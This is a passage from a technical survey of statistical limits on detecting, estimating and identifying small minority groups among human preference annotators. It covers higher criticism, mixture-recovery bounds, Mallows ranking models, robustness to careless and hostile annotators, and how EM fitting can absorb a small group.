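| Second-response choices | Expected, majority only | Expected, 2% minority | Standardised surplus |
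|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 1,503 | 1,663 | 4.5 |
| 6 or more | 473 | 634 | 7.6 |
| 7 or more | 106 | 234 | 12.5 |
| 8 or more | 16 | 92 | 19 |
| 9 or more | 1.4 | 31 | 25 |

The largest surplus is at nine choices, although minority members average seven, as the argument about thresholds predicts.

In the last step, the smallest p-value can produce huge scores by chance, as Donoho and Jin (2015) found by simulation in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*. For sample sizes from 1,000 to 125,000, a 1% false-alarm rate required a cut-off of about 10. Ignoring p-values below $1/n$ reduced the cut-off to about 4. For the same reason, the table above leaves out the people who chose the second response all ten times.

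A simpler test that uses only the highest score has the boundary $(1-\sqrt{1-\beta})^2$ throughout, which is worse than higher criticism's when β is below ¾. For a group of 50 in 10,000, it would need 2.9 answers each, compared with 1.8 for higher criticism. Methods that control the false discovery rate, the usual approach to picking out individual exceptions, have the same weakness here. *Large-scale inference with block structure* (2019) notes that higher criticism is also optimal in the dense range, but that the related Berk-Jones test appears to do better in samples of realistic size.

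### Whole-number scores

The normal approximation is least reliable in the extreme tail, which is the part of the distribution that higher criticism uses. Cai and Wu (2014), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, derived boundaries for a wide class of other distributions. Their result depends on how rare a score is in the majority and how many times more common it is in the minority, and the score with the best combination of the two determines the boundary. They also proved that higher criticism remains optimal under mild conditions.

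The detection boundary depends on how much the minority's members differ among themselves. For $\beta = 0.75$, the boundary is $r = 0.25$ when the minority's scores have variance $\sigma^2 = 1$, about 0.15 when $\sigma^2 = 1.5$, and 0.375 when $\sigma^2 = 0.5$. A more varied minority is easier to detect because more of its members have extreme scores. Detection may then depend on a few people with unusually strong preferences, who may not be typical of the group.

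Detecting a small minority from yes-or-no answers also requires a minimum number of questions per person. Mukherjee, Pillai and Lin (2015), in *Hypothesis testing for high-dimensional sparse binary regression*, considered $n$ units that each give the same number of binary answers, with a rate of ½ when there is no effect. If the minority's share is below $1/\sqrt n$ and the number of answers per unit grows more slowly than $\log n$, every test fails, however strong the minority's preferences are. For example, if 10,000 people each answer five questions at random, about 312 will pick the second response all five times, and that number typically varies by about 17 by chance. Ten people who always pick the second response would be too few to distinguish from this variation.

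Chan (2023), in *Thresholding the Higher Criticism Test Statistic for Optimality in a Heterogeneous Setting*, derived the exact boundary when the number of answers grows in proportion to $\log n$. Applying that formula to the running example's rates gives higher requirements than the normal approximation:

| Minority members in 10,000 | Answers each, normal approximation | Answers each, binary formula |
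|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 25 | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 8.2 | 10.6 |
| 2 | 12.7 | 15.2 |

Even the right-hand column is optimistic for a real study. With 10 minority members and eight answers each, about 15 people would choose the second response at least seven times, compared with 13 if there were no minority. That difference is smaller than the count's typical chance variation of 3.6. With 20 answers each, about 4.6 people would choose the second response at least 15 times, compared with 0.4 without a minority, and most samples would reveal the group. The boundary is where detection becomes possible in an indefinitely large sample, so a study planned exactly at the boundary would probably fail.

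Donoho and Jin give a more extreme example. Their group has $\sqrt n$ members and $r = 0.05$, which is above the boundary. The expected surplus at the best threshold is 1.6 with a million observations and 2.3 with ten billion, but higher criticism reaches about 2.5 by chance with ten billion observations.

In most preference datasets, people also answer different numbers of questions. Chan proved that ordinary higher criticism is then no longer optimal, because people with few answers add noise but little evidence. The remedy is to repeat the test using only people who gave at least $k$ answers, for several values of $k$, and take the largest result. On a site such as LM Arena, where users average fewer than three votes, the evidence for a very small group would have to come from the users who vote the most.

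### When the majority's rate is unknown

Usually, the analyst has to estimate the majority's average from the same data. A shift in the overall average is then uninformative, because a slightly different majority would produce the same shift. Laurent, Marteau and Maugis-Rabusseau (2016), in *Non-asymptotic detection of two-component mixtures with unknown means*, analysed this case. They still assumed that the analyst knows the shape and spread of scores within a group. When the separation is bounded, they proved that the criterion for detection is how

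$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2 \quad\text{compares with}\quad \frac{1}{\sqrt n}.$$

If the left side exceeds the right by a large enough constant factor, a test can keep both error rates as low as desired. If it is smaller by another constant factor, every test will miss some mixtures too often.

The left side is the extra variance that a second group creates. Scores have variance 1 within each group, and mixing two groups raises the variance to $1 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2$. The sample variance fluctuates by about $\sqrt{2/n}$ by chance. A test that rejects the single-group hypothesis when the sample variance is too large therefore attains the best possible rate, and it works for any symmetric distribution with a finite fourth moment.

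Small differences become especially hard to detect when the majority's average is unknown, because the criterion then contains Δ² instead of Δ. Detecting half the separation at the same minority share takes 4 times as many annotators if the analyst knows the majority's average, and 16 times as many if not. Laurent and colleagues write $\varepsilon = n^{-\delta}$ and $\Delta = n^{-r}$, with $r$ now measuring how fast the separation shrinks as $n$ grows. Detection is possible for $r < \tfrac12 - \delta$ when the majority's average is known, but only for $r < \tfrac14 - \tfrac{\delta}{2}$ when it is unknown.

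For binary answers, we have to modify the variance test, because with one answer per person the variance depends only on the overall rate. The corresponding test uses the correlation between answers by the same person, which was about 0.015 in the running example. Each person supplies $m(m-1)/2$ pairs of answers, so a correlation of $\rho$ has an expected z-score of approximately

$$z \approx \rho\sqrt{\frac{n\,m(m-1)}{2}} .$$

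The results for the 2% minority in 10,000 annotators are:

| Answers each | Separation Δ | z-score, average score (majority known) | z-score, correlation (majority unknown) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 1.7 | no information |
| 2 | 1.23 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.51 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 2.76 | 5.5 | 9.9 |

These are expected values, and an actual sample would typically differ from them by about one. Detection is unlikely with two answers each, likely with four, and almost guaranteed with ten. The correlation test overtakes the average at about four answers because its z-score grows almost in proportion to the number of answers, while the average's z-score grows with the square root. An analyst who knows the majority's rate could use both tests, or higher criticism.

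In the sparse range, not knowing the population average makes detection no harder in the limit, because so small a group barely affects the average. Laurent and colleagues attain the boundary of Ingster and of Donoho and Jin with a test based on the distance between the $k$-th highest and $k$-th lowest scores, for $k = 1, 2, 4, 8$ and so on. These distances stay the same when every score shifts by the same amount. The variance test fails in this range because a very small group adds less to the variance than chance does. For 10 people in 10,000 with eight answers each, the correlation test's expected z-score is only 0.4.

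If the spread within groups is also unknown, the analyst can't use the variance either. Verzelen and Arias-Castro showed that, for groups with fixed shares, the smallest detectable Δ² then shrinks with sample size as $n^{-1/3}$ if the groups are unequal in size and $n^{-1/4}$ if they are equal, instead of $n^{-1/2}$. One would expect these rates from tests based on the skewness of the scores, or on their kurtosis (the heaviness of the tails) when the groups are equal and there is no skewness.

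### Uncontested comparisons and unknown directions

So far, the analyst has known which comparisons are contested and which response the minority prefers. Neither is likely in practice.

Comparisons on which the groups agree dilute the score. If only a fraction $c$ of the $m$ comparisons are contested, the groups' averages differ by only $0.4c$, and the separation is $0.87\,c\sqrt{m}$. Ten contested comparisons among 100 give a separation of 0.87, the same as a single contested comparison. Adding 90 comparisons on which the groups agree to 10 contested ones lowers the expected z-score of the correlation test from 9.9 to 0.9. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a comparison of speech synthesis systems for Indian languages, each rater judged 150 sentences. If 15 of those were contested at the running example's rates, a score based on all 150 would have a separation of 1.1, while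 one based on only the contested 15 would have 3.4.

Detection is harder when the analyst doesn't know how the minority's preferences differ from the majority's. A minority might prefer the more cautious response in one comparison and the more detailed one in another, so these differences could cancel out if the analyst only counted how often each person chose the second response. The analyst has to keep each person's answers as a list of $d$ numbers, one for each comparison. Laurent, Marteau and Maugis-Rabusseau (2015), in *Multidimensional two-component Gaussian mixtures detection*, studied this problem with a known majority and a minority that differs in an unknown direction by a bounded distance $\Delta$. Detection requires $\varepsilon\Delta$ to exceed a multiple of $d^{1/4}/\sqrt n$, where $\varepsilon$ is the minority's share and $n$ is the number of annotators. For 100 comparisons,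 $d^{1/4}$ is about 3.2, so not knowing the direction has a similar effect to having a tenth as many annotators.

One of their tests measures the length of the average answer list, since any shared direction makes it longer. Another uses half of the annotators to estimate the direction and then tests the other half's scores along it. The split prevents the analyst from finding a pattern in noise and then confirming it with the same noise. If the minority differs strongly on one unknown comparison, the analyst can test each comparison separately, and the difference needed for detection on that comparison then grows only with $\sqrt{\log d}$.

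When both the majority and the direction are unknown, the analyst can search for a direction in which people vary more than they would without a minority group. Verzelen and Arias-Castro do this with the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, which is the variance in the most variable direction. When all comparisons may matter and the groups' shares are fixed, the Δ² required for detection grows as $\sqrt{d/n}$. If all 10,000 annotators in the running example answered the same ten comparisons, the 2% group would raise the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix to about 1.13, compared with about 1.06 by chance. The analyst could therefore still detect the group without knowing the direction.

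That calculation requires many people to have answered the same questions. If annotators write their own prompts, each comparison may have only one answer, and the analyst must first describe the comparisons by shared features such as length or tone. Summarizing the data this way may discard the difference between the groups. For this reason, Kotekal (2021) extended the theory beyond single scores in *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* and warned that the detection boundary for a summary may differ from the boundary for the original data.

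### Ordinary variation can look like a second group

All of these tests reject the hypothesis that every member of the majority has the same preferences, but people within any group differ somewhat. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, individual annotators' rates of choosing option A ranged from 52.8% to 70.0%. Some of that range may reflect habits such as how often people declared a tie, which ranged from never to a quarter of the time.

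As the previous section showed, a population with no groups produces the same covariance as one with the 2% minority if individual rates vary with a standard deviation of only 5.6 percentage points. In a large enough sample, the correlation test would give a positive result for either population, so it could not be used to distinguish them. This seems to us the most serious obstacle to using these boundaries with real annotators, since adding people makes it more likely that individual variation will be mistaken for a minority group.

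More answers per person help. Suppose that the analyst compares the 2% minority with a population that has no groups, in which individual rates follow a smooth bell-shaped curve (a beta distribution) with the same average and the same correlation:

| Per 10,000 annotators | Second response 3 times out of 3 | Second response at least 8 times out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone identical | 292 | 19 |
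| Smooth variation, no groups | 321 | 36 |
| 98% and 2% groups | 333 | 92 |

With three answers each, smooth variation and a small group produce counts that differ by 12 people, which is less than the chance variation of about 18. With ten answers each, the counts differ by 56, but this difference depends on the shape of the smooth curve. A population with a few more eccentric people than the curve implies could also produce a count of 92, and whether to call those people a group is partly a matter of definition.

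Two tests on real choices show that rejecting homogeneity may imply little about groups. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) tested whether all participants leaned towards the same option on each of 17 questions. The data overwhelmingly rejected this, which establishes that tastes differed, but they would differ whether there were two groups or everyone was different. *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models* (2025) based a test on the gap between the most and least surprising participants. With one outlier removed, the p-value was 0.27, and the paper concluded that the population was fairly homogeneous. Because the test compares extremes, a single unusual person can greatly affect the result.

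Donoho and Jin's 2015 review describes a partial remedy from genetics, where measurements also vary more than theory predicts. The analyst rescales the scores by their observed average and spread before applying higher criticism, so that ordinary variation no longer counts as evidence. Donoho and Jin also shuffled each measurement independently across people, which breaks any links between one person's measurements, and recomputed the statistic 1,000 times. For one leukaemia dataset, the p-value was about 0.01 with shuffling and 0.00005 under the theoretical model. The same shuffle would work for annotators who answered the same questions. It reliably tests whether people differ at all, but it can't distinguish groups from ordinary variation because shuffling destroys both.

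### Moving the boundary

Recruiting more of the small group is usually the most effective way to improve detection. The number of annotators required falls roughly with the square of the minority's share in the sample. For an expected z-score of 3 on the correlation test, a researcher would need about the following numbers:

| Minority share in the sample | Annotators needed, 2 answers each | Annotators needed, 4 answers each |
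|---|---|---|
| 2% | 41,600 | 6,900 |
| 5% | 7,400 | 1,200 |
| 10% | 2,200 | 360 |
| 20% | 760 | 130 |

Oversampling requires some idea of where the group is more common, such as a region, a language or a profession. The same information can also be used to look for the group directly. If 20% of people in one region belong to the minority, compared with 2% elsewhere, people choose the first response 62.0% of the time in that region and 69.2% elsewhere. Comparing single answers from 1,000 people in each place would give an expected z-score of about 3.4. One answer per person is enough here because people can be grouped by region, which their single answers alone don't allow. But the result shows only that the regions differ. It would look the same if everyone in the first region had slightly different preferences from everyone elsewhere.

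When the budget limits the total number of answers, asking fewer people more questions usually works better. Spreading 20,000 answers over 10,000 people gives the correlation test an expected z-score of 1.5, while collecting ten answers from each of 2,000 people gives 4.4. But the sample can become too small. With 100 answers each, it would include only 200 people, about four of them from the minority, and some samples would include no minority members.

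The choice of comparisons matters at least as much. If the minority chose the first response 50% of the time instead of 30%, halving its distance from the majority, the number of annotators needed would rise from the 41,600 in the table to about 656,000. If it chose the first response only 10% of the time, 8,300 would be enough.

Finding such comparisons is difficult when nobody knows who is in the group. Overall disagreement is a poor guide, because a 2% minority barely affects the overall rate. Comparisons that split people evenly mostly reflect disagreement or indifference within the majority. A better approach is to run a pilot in which each person answers many questions, look for comparisons whose answers are correlated, and then give those comparisons to new annotators. Testing on the pilot's own participants would exaggerate the evidence, because 100 comparisons form 4,950 pairs, and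 about 250 of those would appear correlated at the 5% level by chance.

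## Recovery bounds: learning what a small group wants and who is in it

A modest surplus of unusual annotators can show that a second group exists. Learning what the group wants usually takes more data, and identifying its members takes more answers from each person.

### With known memberships

The easiest case is one in which the dataset records every annotator's group. An analyst can then ignore the majority's data and fit the small group's preferences to its own. The typical error, up to a constant, is

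$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{N}},$$

where $d$ is the number of preference parameters and $N$ is the amount of data from the small group. Suppose the 10,000 annotators each make ten comparisons, and each group's preferences have 50 parameters. The 200 minority members supply 2,000 comparisons and the majority supplies 98,000, so the error is about 0.16 for the minority and 0.02 for the majority. The minority's estimates are seven times less accurate even though nothing is hidden, unless the model lets the two groups share most of their parameters.

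### With hidden memberships

Gadat, Kahn and colleagues (2016), in *Parameter recovery in two-component contamination mixtures*, worked out how much accuracy is lost when nobody knows who belongs to the minority. As in the simplest detection problem, each annotator has one score, and the analyst knows exactly how the majority's scores are distributed. The minority's scores have the same distribution shifted by Δ, and the analyst has to estimate both Δ and the minority share ε. If Δ has a known upper limit, the error in the estimate of Δ is of order

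$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon\,\Delta\,\sqrt{n}},$$

up to logarithmic factors. With ε = 0.02, Δ = 1 and 10,000 annotators, this is 0.5. With known memberships, the analyst could average the 200 members' scores and get an error of $1/\sqrt{200}$, or 0.07. An error of 0.5 is large when the true separation is 1, because the analyst could easily conclude that it was 0.5 or 1.5.

A simple estimator shows where the formula comes from. If the majority's scores have mean 0 and variance 1, the minority raises the average score by εΔ and the average squared score by εΔ². Dividing the second increase by the first gives Δ. In this example both increases are 0.02, but the chance variation is about 0.010 in the average score and 0.014 in the average squared score. The ratio is therefore very uncertain, because all 10,000 people add chance variation and only 200 of them produce the increases.

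The analyst needs about 1/(εΔ²) times as many annotators to reach the same accuracy as with known memberships. At Δ = 1 this factor is 1/ε, or 50, so reducing the error to 0.07 would take 500,000 annotators.

Gadat and colleagues obtained their upper bound with a different estimator, which tries a grid of shares and separations and picks the mixture whose density is closest to the data. They also proved that no method can improve on the rate by more than logarithmic factors. The estimated share has a separate error of order $1/(\Delta^2\sqrt n)$. In the example, this is one percentage point, half of the minority's true 2% share.

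Estimation is harder than detection when the groups are close together. With a known majority, detection requires $\sqrt n\,\varepsilon\Delta$ to be large, while estimating Δ to within a small fraction of its value requires $\sqrt n\,\varepsilon\Delta^2$ to be large. Gadat and colleagues simulated 5,000 scores with a minority share of 25% and gradually reduced the separation Δ. Their estimates of Δ and the share were good at larger separations but poor below about 0.24. A test based on the average score would still have an expected z-score of about 4 at that separation, so an analyst could be confident that a minority existed but have little idea of its size or position.

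These results assume that the majority's position is known. If the analyst also has to estimate it, there are three unknowns instead of two, and Gadat and colleagues note that the worst-case error typically shrinks as $n^{-1/6}$ instead of $n^{-1/4}$. Halving the error then takes 64 times as many annotators instead of 16. The worst cases are mixtures whose groups nearly coincide, and estimating the majority's position can require far fewer extra annotators when the groups are further apart.

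The following table shows the best accuracy that an unbiased estimator could achieve in a large sample for the running example. It gives the typical error, in percentage points, in the estimate of how often the minority chooses the first response. The true rate is 30%, and the sample has 10,000 annotators.

| Answers each | Memberships known | Memberships hidden, majority's rate known | Memberships and majority's rate both hidden |
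|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6 | 8.7 | 15 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

With four answers per person, an analyst who doesn't know the majority's rate can probably detect the minority but can learn little about its preferences beyond their general direction. With ten answers per person, the estimate of those preferences is good enough for most purposes. With 20, not knowing who is in the minority adds less than half a percentage point to the error.

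### Why the penalty fades

When group membership is hidden, the amount of information lost depends on how much people's answers reveal about their group. *An Apparent Paradox* (Ahfock and McLachlan, 2019) quantifies this exactly for two groups with bell-shaped scores. The information lost by hiding the group labels equals the information the labels would add for someone who had already seen the scores. This loss is large when the groups overlap heavily, because the scores are then weak evidence of membership, and almost zero when the groups barely overlap, because the analyst can infer the labels from the scores.

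McLachlan and Ahfock (2020), in *Estimation of Classification Rules from Partially Classified Data*, list how efficiently an analyst can learn the rule for assigning people to groups without any labels. In terms of sample size, their figures imply the following:

| Separation Δ | Extra annotators needed without labels, 10% group | Extra annotators needed without labels, equal groups |
|---|---|---|
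| 1 | 280 times as many | 200 times as many |
| 2 | 17 times | 10 times |
| 3 | 3.9 times | 2.8 times |
| 4 | 1.8 times | 1.5 times |

Separation matters much more than group size in the table. This doesn't contradict the factor of 1/ε, because the table measures the accuracy of a rule for sorting everyone, which depends on the majority's position as well as the minority's. The figures also stop at 10%, and extrapolating them to 2% would be risky.

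When the groups overlap heavily, even a few group labels help a great deal. If labels are missing at random, the information lost is proportional to the fraction missing. For two equal groups at Δ = 1, labelling a random tenth of annotators would raise efficiency from 0.5% to about 10% of that with full labelling. Nearly all the useful information would then come from the labelled tenth. If a survey question can reveal which group people belong to, asking it may be far cheaper than recruiting more annotators. For a 2% minority, though, a random tenth of the 10,000 annotators would include only about 20 of its members.

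Ahfock and McLachlan also found that partial labels can be better than complete ones when the labeller skips the people who are hardest to classify, because the missing labels then show where the boundary between the groups lies. This isn't much help in finding an unknown group, since the labeller must already have a good idea of that boundary.

### Who belongs to the group

The rule used earlier, which assigns annotators to the minority when their odds of belonging to it are above even, is called Bayes' rule and is the best possible one. In general, the odds are

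$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\times\prod_{j=1}^{m}\frac{P(\text{answer } j \mid \text{minority})}{P(\text{answer } j \mid \text{majority})}.$$

In the running example, this requires a surplus of at least five second-response choices, which nobody can reach with four answers. The results improve slowly with more answers:

| Answers each | Minority members found, out of 200 | Majority members wrongly included |
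|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 34 | 24 |
| 10 | 77 | 16 |
| 20 | 154 | 13 |
| 40 | 194 | 3 |

With ten answers each, the rule misses most of the members, although an analyst could estimate the group's preferences to within a few points. Lowering the threshold to include everyone who chose the second response at least seven times out of ten would raise the number of members found to 130, but would also bring in 104 people from the majority.

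For bell-shaped scores there is a simple formula for when assignment starts to work. The rule assigns people to the minority if their score is above

$$\frac{\Delta}{2}+\frac{1}{\Delta}\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

It finds more than half of the group only if this threshold is below the group's own average, Δ, which requires

$$\Delta > \sqrt{2\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}}.$$

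For a 2% minority, the required separation is 2.8, or just over ten contested comparisons per person. For a group of 10 in 10,000, it is 3.7, or about 18 comparisons. The detection boundary for a group that small is 2.15, or six comparisons, by the same normal approximation. Finding half the members therefore takes about three times as many answers per person as reaching the detection boundary, and adding annotators does not reduce that number.

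In practice, the analyst also has to estimate the parameters in the rule. One shortcut is to assign each person to a single group, re-estimate each group from its assigned members, and repeat. McLachlan and Ahfock note that this gives inconsistent estimates except in special cases such as equal shares, so the estimates can stay wrong however large the sample is.

### Guarantees for rankings

The results so far concern a single score or a single kind of comparison. For complete rankings, the strongest theorems use the Mallows model, in which each group has a central ranking and its members' rankings vary around it. Each pair of items that a person orders differently from the central ranking multiplies the probability of their ranking by φ, a number between 0 and 1. Nearly everyone reports the central ranking when φ is close to 0, and rankings become nearly random as φ approaches 1.

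Liu and Moitra (2018), in *Efficiently Learning Mixtures of Mallows Models*, gave the first algorithm that provably learns a mixture of any fixed number of Mallows groups from an amount of data polynomial in the number of items and in one divided by the smallest group's share, among other quantities. The algorithm recovers every central ranking exactly and estimates the shares to any desired accuracy, even when the groups differ in size. The guarantee has no practical value for planning a study, because the exponent in the explicit sample-size bound at the end of the proof is $20^{20}$ for two groups.

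Mao and Wu (2022), in *Learning Mixtures of Permutations*, reduced the growth of the guaranteed sample size with the number of items to a logarithm, assuming that all groups have the same known φ. This is the best possible rate, and it means that going from 100 items to 10,000 only about doubles the sample size. The sample size is still polynomial in the inverse of the smallest share, with a degree that grows rapidly with the number of groups. For two groups, the degree is $36^7$, or about 78 billion. Once the algorithm has found the central rankings, it can estimate the groups' shares with an error that falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of sampled rankings.

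These huge exponents come from the proofs, and the real requirements are probably far smaller. Showing that would require a better upper bound, and the known lower bounds don't settle how the requirement grows as a group shrinks. Liu and Moitra proved that learning each of $k$ groups to within a distance μ takes at least about $(1/\mu)^{2k-1}$ rankings, where μ measures the difference between two probability distributions. Halving μ therefore multiplies the requirement by 8 for two groups and by 32 for three. The proof constructs two different mixtures that produce almost the same rankings. Every group in them has the same central ranking, and the groups differ only in how closely their members follow it. The smallest group's share can be as low as about 1 in 160 when there are two groups, but it doesn't shrink as the sample grows, so the difficulty comes from the groups' similarity rather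 than their size.

Two other results assume equal shares. Liu and Moitra considered algorithms that can only query how often a few chosen items appear in particular positions. They constructed pairs of mixtures that such algorithms can't distinguish efficiently. As in the earlier example with responses A, B, C and D, the mixtures look identical until the algorithm queries enough items at once.

Mao and Wu found the exact effect of noise when φ is close to 1 and the number of items is fixed. The required number of rankings grows as

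$$\left(\frac{1}{1-\varphi}\right)^{2\lfloor \log_2 k\rfloor+2}$$

for $k$ equal groups, where the brackets mean rounding down. Halving $1-\varphi$, which measures how strongly people follow their group's ranking, takes 4 times as many rankings for a single group and 16 times as many for two or three groups. The same factors of 4 and 16 appeared in the detection results for known and unknown majorities, and for the same reason: the averages no longer reveal the groups. The proof that this many rankings is enough covers up to 255 groups.

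### Clustering people from their comparisons

The algorithm of Wu and colleagues uses two-way choices, so it is closer to how preference datasets work. It clusters annotators and then fits a Bradley–Terry model to each cluster. Before clustering, it scores each item for each person by subtracting the number of comparisons the item lost from the number it won. This replaces a long list of mostly missing comparisons with one number per item. In the paper's simulations, clustering these scores required far fewer comparisons than clustering the raw answers.

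The error in each cluster's scores is at most a constant times the larger of two terms. The first is proportional to an upper bound on the fraction of people the algorithm misassigns, and the second matches the benchmark $\sqrt{d/N}$ up to logarithmic factors. If misassignments are rare enough, not knowing who belongs to which cluster therefore adds almost nothing to the error, which agrees with the results for well-separated scores.

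However, the algorithm relies on the assumption of equal clusters. To form a cluster, it picks a random person who is not yet in a cluster and groups them with everyone whose counts are similar. After forming all the clusters, it assigns the remaining people arbitrarily. Suppose the first cluster contains 97% of the majority in the running example and none of the minority. That leaves 294 majority members and 200 minority members, so the next cluster is more likely to start from an unusual majority member than from a minority member. If the algorithm forms only two clusters, it may not form one around the minority.

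The simulations' measure of success would not reveal this problem. Wu and colleagues counted a setting as a success if the algorithm misassigned, on average, fewer than 60 of the 1,200 people (5%). A 2% minority would have 24 members, so the algorithm could misassign all of them and still meet this threshold.

The simulations also varied the number of clusters. With too few, the algorithm merged distinct groups, and its estimates were poor. With slightly too many, the estimates stayed accurate because each cluster still consisted mainly of people from one group. With far too many, the clusters became small and noisy. An analyst worried about missing a group therefore has some reason to ask for a few extra clusters, and a stronger reason when some annotators are unreliable.

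### Careless and hostile annotators

People who answer carelessly can look like a group with its own preferences. Suppose 400 of the 10,000 annotators click at random, which gives the same pooled rate as the 2% minority. With ten answers each, about 22 of the 400 would choose the second response at least eight times, so Bayes' rule with the original parameters would assign them to the minority. A mixture model with enough data could give the random clickers their own component at 50%, which would describe their behaviour but not their preferences.

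Hostile annotators are a more serious problem because they can choose what to imitate. If 200 of them coordinate to answer exactly as a real minority of 200 would, no statistical method can distinguish the two groups by their answers. A larger hostile group can invent several minorities. If a real group makes up 2% of annotators and hostile annotators make up 12%, the hostile annotators can create six false groups, each as large and as consistent as the real one. A method that returns the majority and only one of these seven small groups could easily leave out the real one.

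Dmitriev, Buhai and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Mixture Learning when Outliers Overwhelm Small Groups*, address this by returning a list of candidate groups longer than the number of real ones. If $\eta$ is the share of hostile or otherwise arbitrary data, $k$ is the number of real groups and $w$ is the smallest real group's share, a list guaranteed to include every real group needs at least about $k + \eta/w$ entries, which is eight in the example. For well-separated groups, they give an algorithm whose list has at most $k$ plus a constant times $\eta/w$ entries and includes an estimate close to each real group's average. The user doesn't have to know $\eta$ or the groups' shares, only a lower limit on the smallest share.

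The algorithm first makes a long, rough list of possible group centres and draws a small and a large region around each. If the large region contains at most twice as many people as the small one, the algorithm separates the people near that centre from the rest as an isolated clump. It then searches each clump for a group, trying many possible group sizes, and discards any candidate that has too few people nearby.

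For bell-shaped scores, the distance between a real group's average and the nearest candidate is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\log\frac{\eta+w}{w}}$$

when hostile annotators outnumber the group. This is about 1.4 in the example, in units of the spread within a group and before multiplying by the constant. Earlier methods with a guarantee had a corresponding value of about 2.0 and returned a list of around 50 candidates. Dmitriev and colleagues also proved that their error is the best possible unless the list becomes very much longer. Collecting more data does not make this error go to zero, because the hostile annotators' share stays the same and they can place their answers close enough to the group to distort its estimated average.

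The separation between groups must be at least a constant times $\sqrt{\log(1/w)}$. Apart from the constant, this is the separation at which Bayes' rule begins to find half of a group's members. The guarantee therefore applies when each person has given enough answers to be assigned to a group with some confidence, and it is of little use when each person has given only two or three.

Dmitriev and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data with seven groups, whose shares ranged from 2% to 30%, and 12% outliers. With a list of ten candidates, they measured the error for the group each method estimated worst, which was usually the smallest. Their method clearly outperformed the earlier method that had a guarantee, and it did as well as or better than common clustering methods such as k-means. The test used scores in 100 dimensions, not human preferences.

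A longer list can keep the real groups, but it doesn't show which candidates are real. An analyst would need other evidence for that, such as attention checks, written reasons for the choices, or a second round of questions. Searching for smaller groups requires much more checking. If 12% of annotators are unreliable, a search for groups as small as 2% has to allow for about six false candidates, while a search for groups as small as 0.1% has to allow for about 120.

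## Analyses of the EM algorithm: how fitting loses a small group

Even when a dataset contains enough information to find a small group, the fitting procedure can miss it. The EM algorithm never lowers the likelihood from one round to the next, but it can stop at a local optimum, or approach the right answer so slowly that the analyst stops it too early. In either case, the small group can be absorbed into a larger one.

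### The two steps

The algorithm starts from a guess at each component's weight $\pi_k$ and score gaps $d_{kj}$. The E-step (for expectation) computes the probability that annotator $i$ belongs to component $k$, given that guess and the person's answers:

$$w_{ik} = \frac{\pi_k\prod_{j}\sigma(y_{ij}\,d_{kj})}{\sum_l \pi_l\prod_j \sigma(y_{ij}\,d_{lj})}.$$

The M-step (for maximisation) refits every component, counting each annotator in proportion to these probabilities:

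$$\pi_k = \frac1n\sum_i w_{ik}, \qquad d_k = \arg\max_{d}\,\sum_i w_{ik}\sum_j \log\sigma(y_{ij}\,d_j).$$

The two steps then repeat. For two-way choices, the second formula in the M-step is a weighted logistic regression. If scores are linear in a response's features, that regression has no local optima worse than the global one, so any in the whole fit come from the hidden memberships.

The M-step is harder for long rankings. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026), a review, lists several methods that replace the likelihood with a function that is easier to maximise. Nguyen and Zhang (2023) point out in *Efficient and Accurate Learning of Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* that these methods can converge to a different answer from true EM even from the same starting point. They propose a faster algorithm that maximises the true likelihood.

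### How a small component drifts into the majority

In the running example, all the comparisons are of one kind, so each component has a single rate and the M-step is a weighted average. Suppose that each of the 10,000 annotators gives ten answers, and that the algorithm starts with the correct rates, 70% for one component and 30% for the other. Its only mistake is to start with equal weights, which is a common default. Using expected counts instead of a random sample, the second component then changes as follows:

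| Round | Component's weight | How often it chooses the first response | Log-likelihood below that of the true parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 30% | |
| 1 | 14.9% | 47.3% | 114 |
| 2 | 13.5% | 50.0% | 55 |
| 3 | 12.8% | 51.2% | 42 |
| 4 | 12.4% | 51.7% | 39 |
| 5 | 12.1% | 52.0% | 37 |
| Truth | 2% | 30% | 0 |

Most of the damage happens in the first round. With equal weights, anyone who chose each response five times has a 50% probability of belonging to each component. About 1,009 majority members answered that way, five times the size of the whole minority. Summed over everyone, the probabilities give the second component the equivalent of 1,315 majority members and 173 minority members. The M-step averages their answers, which moves the component's rate from 30% to 47%.

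A component at 47% fits ordinary majority members better than one at 30% did. The most common result in the majority is to choose the second response three times out of ten. For someone with that result, the probability of belonging to the component rises from 3.3% in the first round to 5.9% in the second, so the next refit moves the component further towards the majority. The component's falling weight counteracts this, and in the seventh round the rate begins to move back. By then the weight is falling by only about a quarter of a percentage point per round. At that speed, the weight would take about 40 more rounds to reach 2%.

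Many programs would stop long before then. The total log-likelihood in this example is about −61,700, and the fourth round raises it by 3.6. A program that stops when the improvement is less than one part in 10,000 would stop at that round. It would report a second group with 12% of annotators and almost no preference between the two responses. The true parameters have a much higher likelihood, so the data did not cause this failure.

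### Slow convergence that looks like absorption

Naim and Gildea (2012) found the same behaviour in the simulations in *Convergence of the EM Algorithm for Gaussian Mixtures with Unbalanced Mixing Coefficients*. Their data were single scores, with a bell-shaped distribution in each group. In one example, the small group made up 2.5% of the data and had an average of −5, while the large group had an average of 5. The standard deviation within each group was 2.5, so the separation Δ was 4. Separating the groups that far in the running example would take about 21 contested comparisons per person.

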